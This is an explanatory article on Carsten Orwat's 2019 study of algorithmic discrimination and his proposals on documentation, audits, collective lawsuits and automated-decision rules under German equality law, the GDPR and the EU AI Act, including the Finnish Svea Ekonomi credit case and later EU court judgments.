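# Carsten Orwat's proposals for regulating algorithmic discrimination in German and EU law

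## The 2019 study and the problem of proof under German equality law

Carsten Orwat is a researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis, part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In 2019 Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency (below, "the Agency") published his study, which it had funded, of how algorithms can disadvantage people because of their sex, age, origin or other protected traits. The Agency is Germany's equality body. EU law requires each member state to have one to help victims of discrimination, carry out surveys and make recommendations. The English edition, *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, followed in 2020. Its last chapter sets out options for regulators, including documentation duties, tests of algorithms, lawsuits by associations and clearer rules on automated decisions. Many of these options address the same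 problem, which is that German law already forbids discrimination by algorithm but the people it protects can seldom prove it. A bill to reform Germany's main equality statute also aims to improve enforcement. A Bundestag committee discussed the bill at a public hearing on 5 October 2026, as von Stosch (2026) reports in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*.

The study rests on a literature review from February 2018 to July 2019 and on emailed answers from equality bodies in other EU countries. It describes 47 cases, from job advertisements and home rentals to credit scores and policing. Orwat warns that they are not a systematic survey, and many come from the United States, whose law differs. Only some ended in a legal finding of discrimination. In others, researchers had measured unequal treatment or pointed to a risk of it. The opinions are the author's own and do not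 necessarily reflect the Agency's, according to a note at the front. Several cases concern public authorities, but Orwat's conclusions are mainly for the private sector, meaning employers, lenders, insurers and online platforms.

### What the AGG forbids

The General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz, AGG) covers working life and access to goods and services. Section 1 of the official translation, Gesetze im Internet's *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006), lists race or ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation as protected characteristics. It does not list language, political opinion or state of health.

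Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer openly rejects applicants for being over 50. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The AGG forbids this unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. It also allows some direct discrimination. Section 20, for instance, permits different treatment in private contracts if there are objective grounds for it, as with student discounts or separate sauna hours for men and women.

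Orwat uses "algorithmic differentiation" as a neutral term for sorting people with data and software. It becomes discrimination only where it disadvantages people with protected characteristics without justification. The risk often takes the form of what economists call statistical discrimination. For example, an employer who wants productive staff but cannot easily observe productivity relies on a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. The discrimination is direct if the proxy is itself a protected characteristic, such as age, and indirect if it only correlates with one, as part-time work does because more women than men work part-time. In a Belgian case that was still open when Orwat wrote, the energy supplier EDF Luminus refused to supply anyone in a postcode area where it thought many people were bad payers, even residents who were solvent.

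Machine learning replaces the single proxy with a model that weighs many variables. Deleting the protected characteristic from the data may then do little to prevent discrimination, because other variables carry the same information. Orwat describes an experiment in which De-Arteaga and colleagues used 397,340 online biographies to train software that assigns people to occupations. Even after the researchers removed first names and pronouns, the software's accuracy for men and women still followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. A faulty rule in an automated system can also harm more people than one prejudiced personnel officer, because it affects every decision the system makes.

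### Section 22 and its three showings

Victims of discrimination often lack evidence, even when no computer is involved, because the other side holds the facts. The anti-discrimination association BUG gives this as the reason for section 22 AGG, which eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. Following a legal commentary by Ebert, Orwat writes that claimants must first prove that the other side treated them differently from other people, and that they differ from those people in a protected characteristic. They must also produce evidence that makes it substantially probable that the characteristic caused the different treatment.

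Showing different treatment requires a comparison. Tenants can ask their neighbours what rent they pay. But when a website shows each visitor a personal price, ranking or advertisement, visitors have nothing to compare theirs with, and an offer that keeps changing may disappear before anyone records it. People may not even know that they missed something. In a Danish case, companies allegedly used Facebook to show job advertisements to men only, and the Danish equality body could act only because people who had seen the advertisements reported them.

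Claimants have to name the right protected characteristic, which can be difficult even though they know their own age and sex. Someone refused a loan because of their postcode may not suspect that the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin. Companies may hide such proxies on purpose or be unaware of them.

Orwat regards proving the link between the treatment and the characteristic as the more serious obstacle. Researchers who have looked for such a link needed more data than any claimant could collect. In a study of three American job sites, Chen gathered search results on 355,000 candidates and found that women ranked slightly lower than men with otherwise identical features, but could not determine why. Section 22 requires only a substantial probability of a link, not proof of the exact mechanism, so a disparity of this kind could still carry weight in court, although collecting the data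 takes programming, statistics and money.

A claimant with good evidence may still decide not to sue, because applicants depend on the goodwill of the company they want to work for and a lost case is expensive. Claimants also have only two months to assert a claim under the AGG, which the 2026 reform bill would extend to four, according to Stein (2026), in *Diskriminierungsschutz im Arbeitsverhältnis ist eine Machtfrage*. The general information duties in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require a company to state why it processes personal data, but Orwat doubts that this tells people anything about the consequences, which they would need to know for a discrimination claim.

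### A hiring tool that penalises career gaps

In an invented example, a company receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, and a hiring tool decides who gets an interview. The tool has no information on anyone's sex. It marks down career gaps of more than a year so heavily that nobody with such a gap passes, and it passes half of the remaining applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
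| With a career gap | 20 | 60 |
| Without a career gap | 80 | 40 |
| Passed by the tool | 40 | 20 |

Men pass at twice the rate of women, but men and women without career gaps have the same one-in-two chance of passing. The disadvantage comes entirely from the rule on gaps, which applies to three times as many women as men, so this is indirect discrimination. Real systems have used similar criteria. In Orwat's Case 29, the Polish organisation Fundacja Panoptykon objected to a state system for classifying unemployed people, partly because it took account of time spent on childcare, which statistically affects women more often.

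A rejected woman with a career gap sees only an email saying that the company has chosen other candidates. Her rejection alone is weak evidence of discrimination, since the tool also rejected 60 of the 100 men. She does not know how many people applied, how many of each sex got through, or that career gaps counted. She can easily prove that she is a woman, but to prove worse treatment she needs the pass rates, or at least some comparable men who got interviews. To connect the treatment with her sex, she needs to know about the rule on gaps and show that it mainly disadvantages women. Public statistics on childcare might help her show this, but only once she knows the rule exists.

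Her position would be much stronger if she had the whole table. If the tool gave men and women equal chances, a difference as wide as 40 to 20 would arise by luck only two or three times in a thousand such rounds. Section 22 sets no numerical threshold, so a court would have to decide whether this was enough to shift the burden of proof.

If it did, the employer would have to justify the rule. It could cite the aim of hiring people with up-to-date skills, but saving money on recruitment would not suffice by itself. The employer would have to show that excluding people with gaps serves its aim, perhaps with data on how earlier recruits performed, and that no milder means would serve it equally well. The invented employer seems vulnerable on this last point, because a short skills test would measure skills more directly than a career gap does. The legal authors Dzida and Groh, whom Orwat cites,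 expect real employers to struggle to justify their rules too. Scientific studies may show that a selection system is suitable, but they do not rule out a less intrusive one that works as well. An employer who has kept no record of the criteria and their weights may be unable to explain the decision at all.

### Case 22: a refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 a man in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi refused. He was a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated area, with no record of payment defaults, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The company had not looked at his income. When he asked for reasons, it first said it did not have to give any, then referred to a credit score from an outside service.

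That service awarded points based on how common poor credit records were in the groups an applicant belonged to. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also counted. The applicant would have scored high enough for the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

He did not have to establish any of this alone. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated his complaint for more than a year and then brought the lender, Svea Ekonomi, before the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Svea Ekonomi replied that its method pursued an acceptable aim by proportionate means and complied with the law on credit data. It also said that checking salary or tax certificates did not suit a fast, automated purchase. The tribunal rejected this defence and found direct multiple discrimination,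 meaning direct discrimination on several grounds at once. It held that the lender had not refuted the presumption against it. The tribunal did not accept assumptions based on other people's data as a reason for refusing a loan, particularly where the applicant had no chance to show an actual ability to pay.

The decision dates from 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish press release republished by the European Data Protection Board. Orwat's study mentions a fine of 100,000 euros, but the company would owe it only if it did not change its policy within six months, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final. In 2019, Finland's data protection authority also ordered the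 company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain the logic of its automated decisions.

In a statement on Equinet's website, the ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said that other creditors appeared to use similar scores. The lender's country manager agreed on this point, telling the news outlet MTV Uutiset that such scoring was very common and that the matter concerned the whole industry.

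A German applicant in the same position would have had a harder time. When Orwat wrote, the Agency could neither sue nor demand that a company disclose information, so nobody could have done for the applicant what the Finnish ombudsman did. The AGG is also narrower than the Finnish law. It protects sex and age, but it would cover mother tongue and place of residence only as proxies for a listed characteristic, such as ethnic origin. The Finnish case was also comparatively simple, because the score used sex as an input and anyone who obtained the scoring rules could see the discrimination in them. That would not be possible with the invented hiring tool.

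### Orwat's diagnosis

Orwat concludes that a further ban "does not appear necessary within the scope of labour and civil law", because the AGG applies to worse treatment at work and in access to goods and services whether or not an algorithm is involved. However, he cautions that software that infers moods, character traits or psychological weaknesses may create grounds for discrimination that the list of protected characteristics does not cover, and that legislators may have to extend the list.

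Orwat considers it a weakness that the AGG "is limited to the individual enforcement of rights". Victims can sue for damages or compensation, and section 21 AGG also lets a victim of discrimination in a private contract seek an injunction against further disadvantage. Orwat's claim that no one can have the discriminatory practice itself prohibited is therefore slightly too strong, though the right to seek an injunction also belongs to the individual. In the hiring example, a woman who won her case would receive money, but the tool could go on rejecting the next applicant with a career gap. Orwat considers such case-by-case correction poorly suited to systems that may treat a great many people worse at once.

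Orwat sees the same flaw in data protection law, which also relies on individuals to notice what happens to their data, foresee the consequences and act. A duty to label automated decisions would not relieve them of this, because they would learn from the label that a system exists but not what effects it has.

The study proposes making evidence easier to obtain through documentation duties, audits and lawsuits by associations. It does not propose rewriting section 22. The Agency's fact sheet on the study goes further and says that the AGG's rules on the burden of proof "need to be addressed". BUG also favours extending the eased burden of proof, and later reform proposals took up the idea. A lower threshold would help the woman in the hiring example if she already had a suspicion and a few facts to support it, but it would not have helped the women in Denmark, who had no way of knowing that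 the job advertisements existed.

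## Proposals for documentation, testing and collective enforcement

Orwat wants to relieve victims of much of the work of proving discrimination. Companies would have to record how their systems make decisions. The Agency would test systems and see those records if it suspected discrimination, and associations could go to court. Orwat justifies this by the principle of subsidiarity, under which a body that represents individuals should step in where they cannot protect themselves.

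### Documentation and who may see it

AlgorithmWatch (2022), a research and advocacy organisation, collected a German case from an anti-discrimination advice centre. A woman with a good income and, as far as she knew, no negative entries at the credit agency Schufa was turned down after a credit check. She phoned the company that had run the check, and an employee guessed that the system had probably combined her age and sex. She could not contest the decision, and she had no evidence other than the employee's guess.

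Orwat proposes requiring anyone who uses an AI system, or another system particularly prone to discriminate, to document how it works. The documentation would cover the decision rules, with their criteria and weightings, and the effects on people, including possible discrimination. Some legal scholars also want logs of the program's steps or of the characteristics used in a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Orwat cites, want developers to record their choices, such as which data and variables they used. The researchers call humans the "ultimate black box" and think good records could make discrimination by software easier to prove in court than discrimination by people.

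The GDPR already requires records of data processing, but these list details such as purposes and categories of data, not how a system weighs the data. Orwat suggests developing these records further for algorithmic decisions and adding discrimination to the risk assessments that the GDPR requires for some processing. The EU's AI Act has since introduced separate documentation duties for high-risk systems.

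Documentation can help the defendant too. Once section 22 AGG shifts the burden of proof, an employer has to show how a decision came about. With documentation, the employer in the hiring example could at least produce the rule on career gaps and the reasons for choosing it. But the same record would give the rejected woman the fact she lacked, so an employer might prefer not to keep one. Keeping no records carries little risk at present because few claimants get far enough to shift the burden of proof, which is a good reason to make documentation compulsory.

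Orwat proposes that the Agency, but not the public, get access to these records in specific cases of suspected discrimination, under conditions set by statute. Companies usually refuse disclosure on the grounds that it would reveal trade secrets, infringe copyright, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system. Restricting access to the Agency meets most of these concerns because the Agency is neither a competitor nor an applicant.

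The trade-secret objection still has some force. Orwat wants companies to document their criteria and weightings, the kind of information Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected in 2014 when it refused to make Schufa disclose its scoring formula. Claimants would also gain little from the Agency's access unless the Agency could share its findings with them. Orwat leaves the rules on access and release to the legislator.

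Orwat recommends only examining whether the Agency should also have access to data sets and program code, along with ways to protect secrets. Access to the data would help because many of the risks in the study come from data that reflect earlier unequal treatment, which a list of decision rules would not reveal. Someone would still have to find out who produced the data and how, which takes expertise. Specialists can test the code, even though most of the people it affects cannot understand it.

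Making access depend on suspicion leaves a gap, because someone must first find a suspicious pattern. The rejected woman in the hiring example has only a standard email, which would hardly justify opening the employer's files.

### Testing without the code

Testers can often find such a pattern from the outside by comparing how a system treats different people. In Case 46 of Orwat's study, researchers ran different sets of data through the online face recognition services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and identified unequal treatment from the results alone. Orwat adds that poorer recognition of a group may become discrimination only through how people use the software, for instance if the police stop members of that group more often or an employer hires fewer of them.

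Orwat takes five types of algorithm audit for online platforms from Sandvig and colleagues. In a code audit, specialists examine the program. A non-invasive user audit collects data on how ordinary users interact with the platform. In a scraping audit, researchers send the platform repeated queries and store the answers, as Chen did to collect search results from three American job sites. In a sock puppet audit, a computer program creates and controls invented users. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire real people through an online service to use the platform.

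Sock puppets resemble an older method in which researchers send employers invented applications and compare the replies. The result depends on what the testers vary. Suppose they sent the invented hiring tool pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. The tool has no information on sex, so it would treat both applications the same and the testers would find nothing. They would discover the problem only by varying the career gap or by obtaining the pass rates of real applicants. Orwat argues that equality bodies have useful knowledge of which groups are at risk and which seemingly neutral criteria correlate with protected characteristics.

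Testers also have to decide what counts as an equal result. The hiring tool does badly on statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that succeeds, but it does well if testers compare only applicants without career gaps. Computer scientists have proposed several measures, and Orwat cites Chouldechova's finding, from software that predicts reoffending, that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. Orwat regards the choice between them as a political one that neither programmers nor the companies using the software should make alone.

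External audits fail where nobody can record the results. Orwat's examples are closed administrative procedures and offers that a company makes to only one person. Platform data can also be inaccessible, as researchers found with the transport company Uber. In some cases, discrimination came to light only in legal disputes, when the other side had to disclose part of its data analysis or criteria. Orwat therefore warns against generalizing from the successful audits, and suggests that online platforms may be studied so often because they are comparatively easy to study. The successes are weak evidence that audits would work on a bank's internal credit decisions, for example.

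An audit may establish that a system treats groups differently without revealing why. The cause can lie in the data, the algorithm, the staff who act on its recommendations or some combination of these. To find it, testers need closer access so that they can change the inputs or parts of the decision rules and see how the results change. They may also have to observe the staff. Where software only advises, as in the Polish and Austrian systems for classifying unemployed people, Orwat recommends looking at the final outcome, including the human decisions.

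Orwat proposes that the Agency conduct audits without prior suspicion, for example of online platforms, if necessary together with research institutes. The Agency's existing mandate to carry out surveys on discrimination would cover these audits, so they would seem to require no new power as long as the testers used public data. The findings could provide the suspicion needed to gain access to a company's documentation. Where there is too little public data, Orwat would extend the equality bodies' rights of access, possibly by obliging companies to give them information.

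### Forms of collective action

The English edition of the study refers to "collective redress", a "class action suit" and a "right of collective action by associations" without distinguishing them, although they are different legal instruments. The table shows how these three and two related instruments apply to the hiring example.

| Form | Who sues | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Class action | One or more victims, for everyone in the same position | One rejected woman sues on behalf of all the women with career gaps |
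| Right of action for associations (Verbandsklage) | A recognised association, in its own name and in the general interest | An association asks the court to prohibit the rule on gaps, and no applicant has to take part |
| Action over a victim's rights (Prozessstandschaft) | An association, in its own name | An association claims the compensation that the employer owes one woman |
| An equality body's own right to sue | The public body | The Agency takes the employer to court |
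| Support in court | The victim | The woman sues, and an association or the Agency assists her |

In an open letter on reform of the AGG, AlgorithmWatch (2023) called for associations to have both a right of action and the power to assert victims' rights. When Orwat wrote, section 23 of the AGG only allowed anti-discrimination associations to assist a claimant at a hearing. The 2026 draft reform would widen the Agency's involvement in court proceedings, which the civil rights organisation GFF (2026) welcomes, but someone else would still have to bring the case.

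Orwat proposes a right of action for associations and calls it "a necessary response". He argues that one algorithm may disadvantage a great many people, that they can seldom notice or prove it, and that the AGG leaves enforcement to individuals.

The study cannot show how common discriminatory systems are, but the argument for collective enforcement holds without this, because one court order against a system's discriminatory rule would protect everyone the system assesses. A collective suit would be harder to frame against a system that makes each customer a different offer.

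The point about individual enforcement is largely right, except in employment. Section 17 AGG allows a works council, or a trade union represented in the business, to take an employer to court over a gross breach of the rules, but not to claim compensation on a victim's behalf. A works council might therefore already be able to challenge the hypothetical hiring tool, but there is no comparable provision for tenants and borrowers.

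The difficulty of seeing how algorithms are used is a weaker argument for association suits. AlgorithmWatch contends that such suits could play a central role because it is often unclear where companies use these systems and how they work. Unlike a single applicant, an association can compare complaints from several people, pay for a statistician and act without needing the employer's goodwill. But it is no better able to notice that a platform never showed a job advertisement to women. Orwat concedes elsewhere in the study that someone must first perceive a possible harm and take the initiative to sue, and considers regular surveys by equality bodies, research institutes or specialised authorities more suitable for barely perceptible discrimination. An association's right to sue would therefore depend on the testing and access to information that Orwat also proposes.

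The argument also does not favour associations over a public body. In the Finnish credit case, the ombudsman took the lender to the tribunal. Orwat writes that institutions acting in place of individuals seem even more effective than institutions helping them, yet his list of proposals does not include a right for the Agency to sue. An association has the advantage of being independent of the state, while a public body can more easily be given legal powers to demand documents. A legislator could allow both to sue.

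Calls for collective action predate the debate about algorithms. Orwat cites Berghahn, Egenberger and colleagues (2016), who reviewed the AGG for the Agency in *Evaluation des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes*, as long-standing supporters. DeZIM, a German research institute for integration and migration, reports that business representatives mostly consider the existing rules sufficient and want to protect firms from further regulation. This objection concerns the cost of enforcement in general and does not address the point that victims of algorithmic discrimination may never learn of it.

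### The Agency and its European counterparts

In 2019 the Agency's main tasks under the AGG were the three that EU law requires of every equality body. It could not sue, demand disclosure or investigate a company. According to Orwat, some other EU countries provided for a right of action, including Belgium, Romania and the United Kingdom, which was then still a member.

Orwat emailed several equality bodies to ask how they dealt with algorithms, and the study reports answers from Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Slovenia, sent in March and April 2019. Equality bodies generally had little experience with algorithms and few cases. The Czech answer, about discriminatory insurance rates, is the best evidence that equality bodies need a power to demand information. The staff wrote that they could not have handled the case if insurers had not been obliged to hand over data on request, because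 they needed the companies' statistics and actuarial methods to judge whether there was discrimination.

The Danish staff had found the Facebook job advertisements comparatively easy to examine once people reported them, because the advertisers had selected directly by age and sex. To understand and challenge a more complex algorithm, they would need computer specialists and full access to it, but they thought such access unlikely because of trade secrets. Unia, the Belgian body, considered staff who understand both data and discrimination law more important than technical tools. It preferred lasting partnerships with computer scientists to building the expertise in-house.

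Slovenia's equality body suggested the most extensive legal duties. It said that users of automated decision systems might have to report them to equality bodies, and that ignoring a request for data should have legal consequences. It also suggested that some public bodies might have to collect equality data, meaning statistics on the situation of protected groups. A reporting duty would partly close the gap in Orwat's documentation proposal, since the Agency would know of a system before anyone suspected it of discrimination. The four bodies giving these views would themselves gain from stronger powers, and only the Czech and Danish bodies described an actual investigation.

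Orwat also proposes that the Agency have technical expertise, which it could build up itself or obtain from research institutes. The Agency would gain little from a right to see data sets if nobody there could analyse them. Equinet, in its notice on the study, adds that equality bodies need secure and sufficient resources as well as powers.

Orwat also wants the Agency to advise companies before they use a system. In KIT's 2019 press release on the study, *Diskriminierungsrisiko*, he calls preventive measures the most sensible approach and says the goal is software that is free of discrimination by design. The Agency could explain which characteristics a company may use, which proxies are risky and how to apply a fairness measure. At present developers may have to wait for a court ruling to learn whether a design is lawful, and Orwat fears that this uncertainty leads to bad investments or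 prevents innovation. Unia already offered companies an online questionnaire for finding diversity problems in their workforce, and suggested that a similar tool could cover algorithms. Advising companies could create a conflict of roles, because the Agency might later have to help a victim of a system it had advised on, and the proposals include no rule for that situation.

Orwat proposes that the Agency remain responsible for discrimination cases whether or not an algorithm is involved. If separate authorities handled the two kinds of case, victims would have to know how a decision was made before they could complain. Some cases could fall under either authority, such as when a personnel officer follows a computer's ranking. Orwat expects the distinction to become harder to draw and fears that separate procedures would lead to different levels of protection. The Agency could still cooperate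 with data protection authorities.

Public authorities would have to consult the Agency when they buy systems that are prone to discrimination, and again before they use them. The fact sheet on Orwat's study also calls for mandatory involvement when public bodies acquire algorithms. This would give the Agency influence in an area that the AGG largely leaves out, including decisions such as refusals of state benefits. If an authority consults the Agency before the purchase, it can still write testing and documentation requirements into the contract. But Orwat proposes no veto, so an authority could hear the Agency's objections and buy the system anyway.

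## Proposals for rules on automated decisions, and EU law since

Records, tests and lawsuits mostly help people after a company has decided against them. Orwat also wants clearer law on which characteristics a company may use in its decisions, which calculations it may rely on, and which decisions it should not leave to a computer. The AGG already rules out certain characteristics as criteria, so this would not be a new kind of law.

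### Inferred characteristics

Orwat argues for reviewing the AGG's list of protected characteristics because software may be able to infer traits such as a person's suggestibility, depression or social status. Biometric features, political opinion and state of health are possible additions. The GDPR already gives them special protection as sensitive data, but a company may still process such data if the person explicitly consents.

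Orwat is also concerned that companies can exploit people's dependence. A company that knows how badly someone needs a job or a service can offer worse terms, and the person may have to accept them. Orwat proposes using the AGG against this kind of abuse, but only after more research, because little is known about how companies use automated decision systems.

A longer list of protected characteristics would not help much by itself, because claimants would still have to prove the characteristic. People rarely know that software has classed them as suggestible, and the software may be wrong. A ban on the practice avoids this problem. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. European Parliament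 Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. An online shop that guesses a customer's mood and raises the price might still fall outside both bans.

### Objective grounds and recognised methods

The "objective grounds" that can justify unequal treatment under section 20 AGG include preventing danger and protecting privacy. Lawyers disagree on whether a company's wish to avoid financial losses is also an objective ground. If none of the statute's examples applies, a court has to weigh the individual case, so developers cannot be sure in advance which characteristics they may use.

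Under a separate rule, insurers may differentiate by religion, disability, age or sexual identity if they follow "recognised principles of risk-adequate calculations", for instance by assessing risk from relevant and accurate statistics. If people over 75 made more insurance claims and missed more loan payments, an insurer could rely on this rule, but a bank with equally good statistics would have to argue that it had an objective ground. The legal scholar Schiek, whom Orwat cites, objects that insurance statistics reinforce stereotypes and opposes extending the exception to banking. Yet credit scoring in online trade uses protected characteristics, and companies justify this by their economic interests.

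Orwat doubts that it is still clear which methods count as "recognised". There are now so many algorithms, accuracy measures and fairness criteria that experts may disagree about which are suitable. The study therefore suggests considering binding rules on which methods, characteristics and purposes are permitted, and on how a method becomes recognised.

Such rules would make the law more predictable, but they could weaken protection if they allowed an accurate forecast as sufficient justification. A lender like the one in the Finnish credit case might then have a defence.

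### How Article 22 works

Orwat calls the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions one of the most important protections against algorithmic discrimination. The restriction, in Article 22, applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ending a contract has a legal effect, and one commentator considers missing out on a favourable interest rate similarly significant. A rejected job application would probably qualify too.

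The decision must also be based "solely" on automated processing. According to Martini, a legal scholar cited in the study, a decision falls outside the article if a person has real power over its content and regularly uses that power, but occasional checks are not enough. Scholz, another commentator, adds that a decision is still solely automated if a person merely confirms the computer's result. The employer in the hiring example could therefore not avoid Article 22 by having a personnel officer click "approve". But if the officer read the applications and sometimes overruled the tool, the article would probably not apply, even if the tool's ranking still influenced most decisions.

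Three exceptions allow a company to automate a decision: if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use sensitive data also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The GDPR's list of sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can state their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Some lawyers think people need good reasons to demand human intervention, although the GDPR's preamble calls for these safeguards "in any case". Martini and Nink argue that the company must genuinely consider what the person says. These rights are of little use to people who do not know that a computer made the decision or how it harmed them.

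The GDPR also requires companies to disclose that they make automated decisions and give meaningful information about their logic, significance and expected consequences. According to Scholz, people must be able to understand how the system arrives at a rating and what weight the rating carries, but the company need not reveal source code. Before using such a system for extensive assessments of people, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment. If this shows high risks, the company must report them to the supervisory authority, which can prohibit the processing.

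### Orwat's changes to Article 22

Orwat suggests treating a decision as solely automated if nobody can follow how the system reached its recommendation, even when a human makes the final choice. Human involvement would count only if the decision-makers understood the recommendation and could explain it to the person affected. This would discourage companies from using opaque models and leaving staff to approve the results. The proposal would not affect the invented hiring tool, because its rule on career gaps is easy to understand. For complex models, lawyers would have to settle what counts as understanding. Hoeren and Niehoff, whom Orwat cites, point out that techniques exist for finding a model's most important criteria, but the results are only approximate.

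Companies would also have to disclose the risks of discrimination before making an automated decision. Orwat hopes this would allow people to refuse consent. He also wants research into whether such a duty could make up for the weak information rights in the AGG, for example in job applications. An applicant who refused might lose the chance of the job, so the greater benefit would probably be that companies have to look for discrimination before they can report the risk.

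Orwat doubts that people should be left to protect themselves, including through consent, which they may give years before the data affect a decision. He considers it particularly problematic that explicit consent can permit automated decisions based on protected characteristics. The study calls for corrections to the rules on consent but does not draft a replacement.

The study also reports a conflict between the two laws, which the lawyer Ernst calls a possible dilemma. The GDPR lets people consent to an automated decision, but the AGG forbids discrimination even if the victim has agreed to it. The two rules are compatible if consent under the GDPR covers only the use of an automated procedure. A loan applicant could then agree to an automated credit check and still sue if the lender rejected the application because of the applicant's ethnic origin. The danger is that companies and customers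 will assume that consent also covers discrimination.

Orwat would prefer decisions to involve an exchange with the person affected before they become final. The Finnish borrower, for example, never had a chance to show that he could pay. The exchange could be automated to keep some of the efficiency gains. Companies could also publish their customer categories and let people choose their own category. For online platforms, Orwat cites proposals to hide users' names or to rank job candidates so that the results reflect each group's share of the population.

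### Two judgments on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since answered some of the questions about Article 22. Its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) concerned an applicant who was refused a loan after the credit agency Schufa gave the bank a poor score. Schufa argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank would not know and Schufa would not have to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

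Like Orwat's proposal, the judgment extends Article 22 to some decisions in which a human takes part, but it uses a different test. If a bank clerk understands the score and almost always follows it, the score would meet the Court's test but not Orwat's. If the clerk does not understand the score but often departs from it, the score would meet Orwat's test but not the Court's.

The second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that customers can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The company might instead show how different personal data would have changed the result. If it claims the information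 is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Wischmeyer, whom Orwat's study cites, had argued that the GDPR gave no right to a detailed explanation of each decision. The judgment gives people a stronger right to an explanation than Wischmeyer described, which could help the rejected woman in the hiring example. If Article 22 applied, she could ask how her data had led to the rejection and learn that a shorter career gap would have improved her chances. She would still not know the pass rates for men and women. She would also have to ask, because the judgment does not require companies to disclose risks of discrimination in advance.

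A pending EU reform could still change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change in a February 2026 draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

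White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged as of December 2026. The package also affects other GDPR rights. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that warns of weaker data protection for all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights.

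### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act classes many systems for hiring, credit checks and life and health insurance as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias and document how the systems work. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the package, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed them. It became law in July, and its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 in fields including employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

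The table covers the rules closest to Orwat's proposals.

| Rule in the AI Act | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans (Article 5) | Prohibits certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition | Original bans apply since February 2025 |
| Documentation and logging (Articles 11, 12 and 26) | Providers describe the system's design, and users keep its logs for at least six months | Applies from December 2027 |
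| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies assess risks to fundamental rights before use | Applies from December 2027 |
| Notice (Article 26) | Users of a high-risk system tell people that it helps make decisions about them | Applies from December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | People can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | Formally applies since August 2026 |
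| Access for equality bodies (Article 77) | Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation they need for their work | Formally applies since August 2026 |

The last two rules probably have little effect yet. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define this category do not apply until December 2027. Equality bodies can request only documentation created under the Act, and companies do not yet have to produce most of it.

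Article 77 is close to Orwat's proposal that the Agency see a company's records when it suspects discrimination. If the records are not enough, an equality body can ask for a technical test of the system. Under the 2026 amendments, equality bodies send their requests for documentation to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, rather than to the company. They keep any power that other laws give them to ask companies directly, but the Agency had no such power when Orwat wrote.

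The right to an explanation is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a high-risk system. The duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights is narrower than Orwat's idea of adding discrimination to risk assessments. As adopted in 2024, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit checks or for life and health insurance, so a private employer with a hiring tool does not have to do the assessment.

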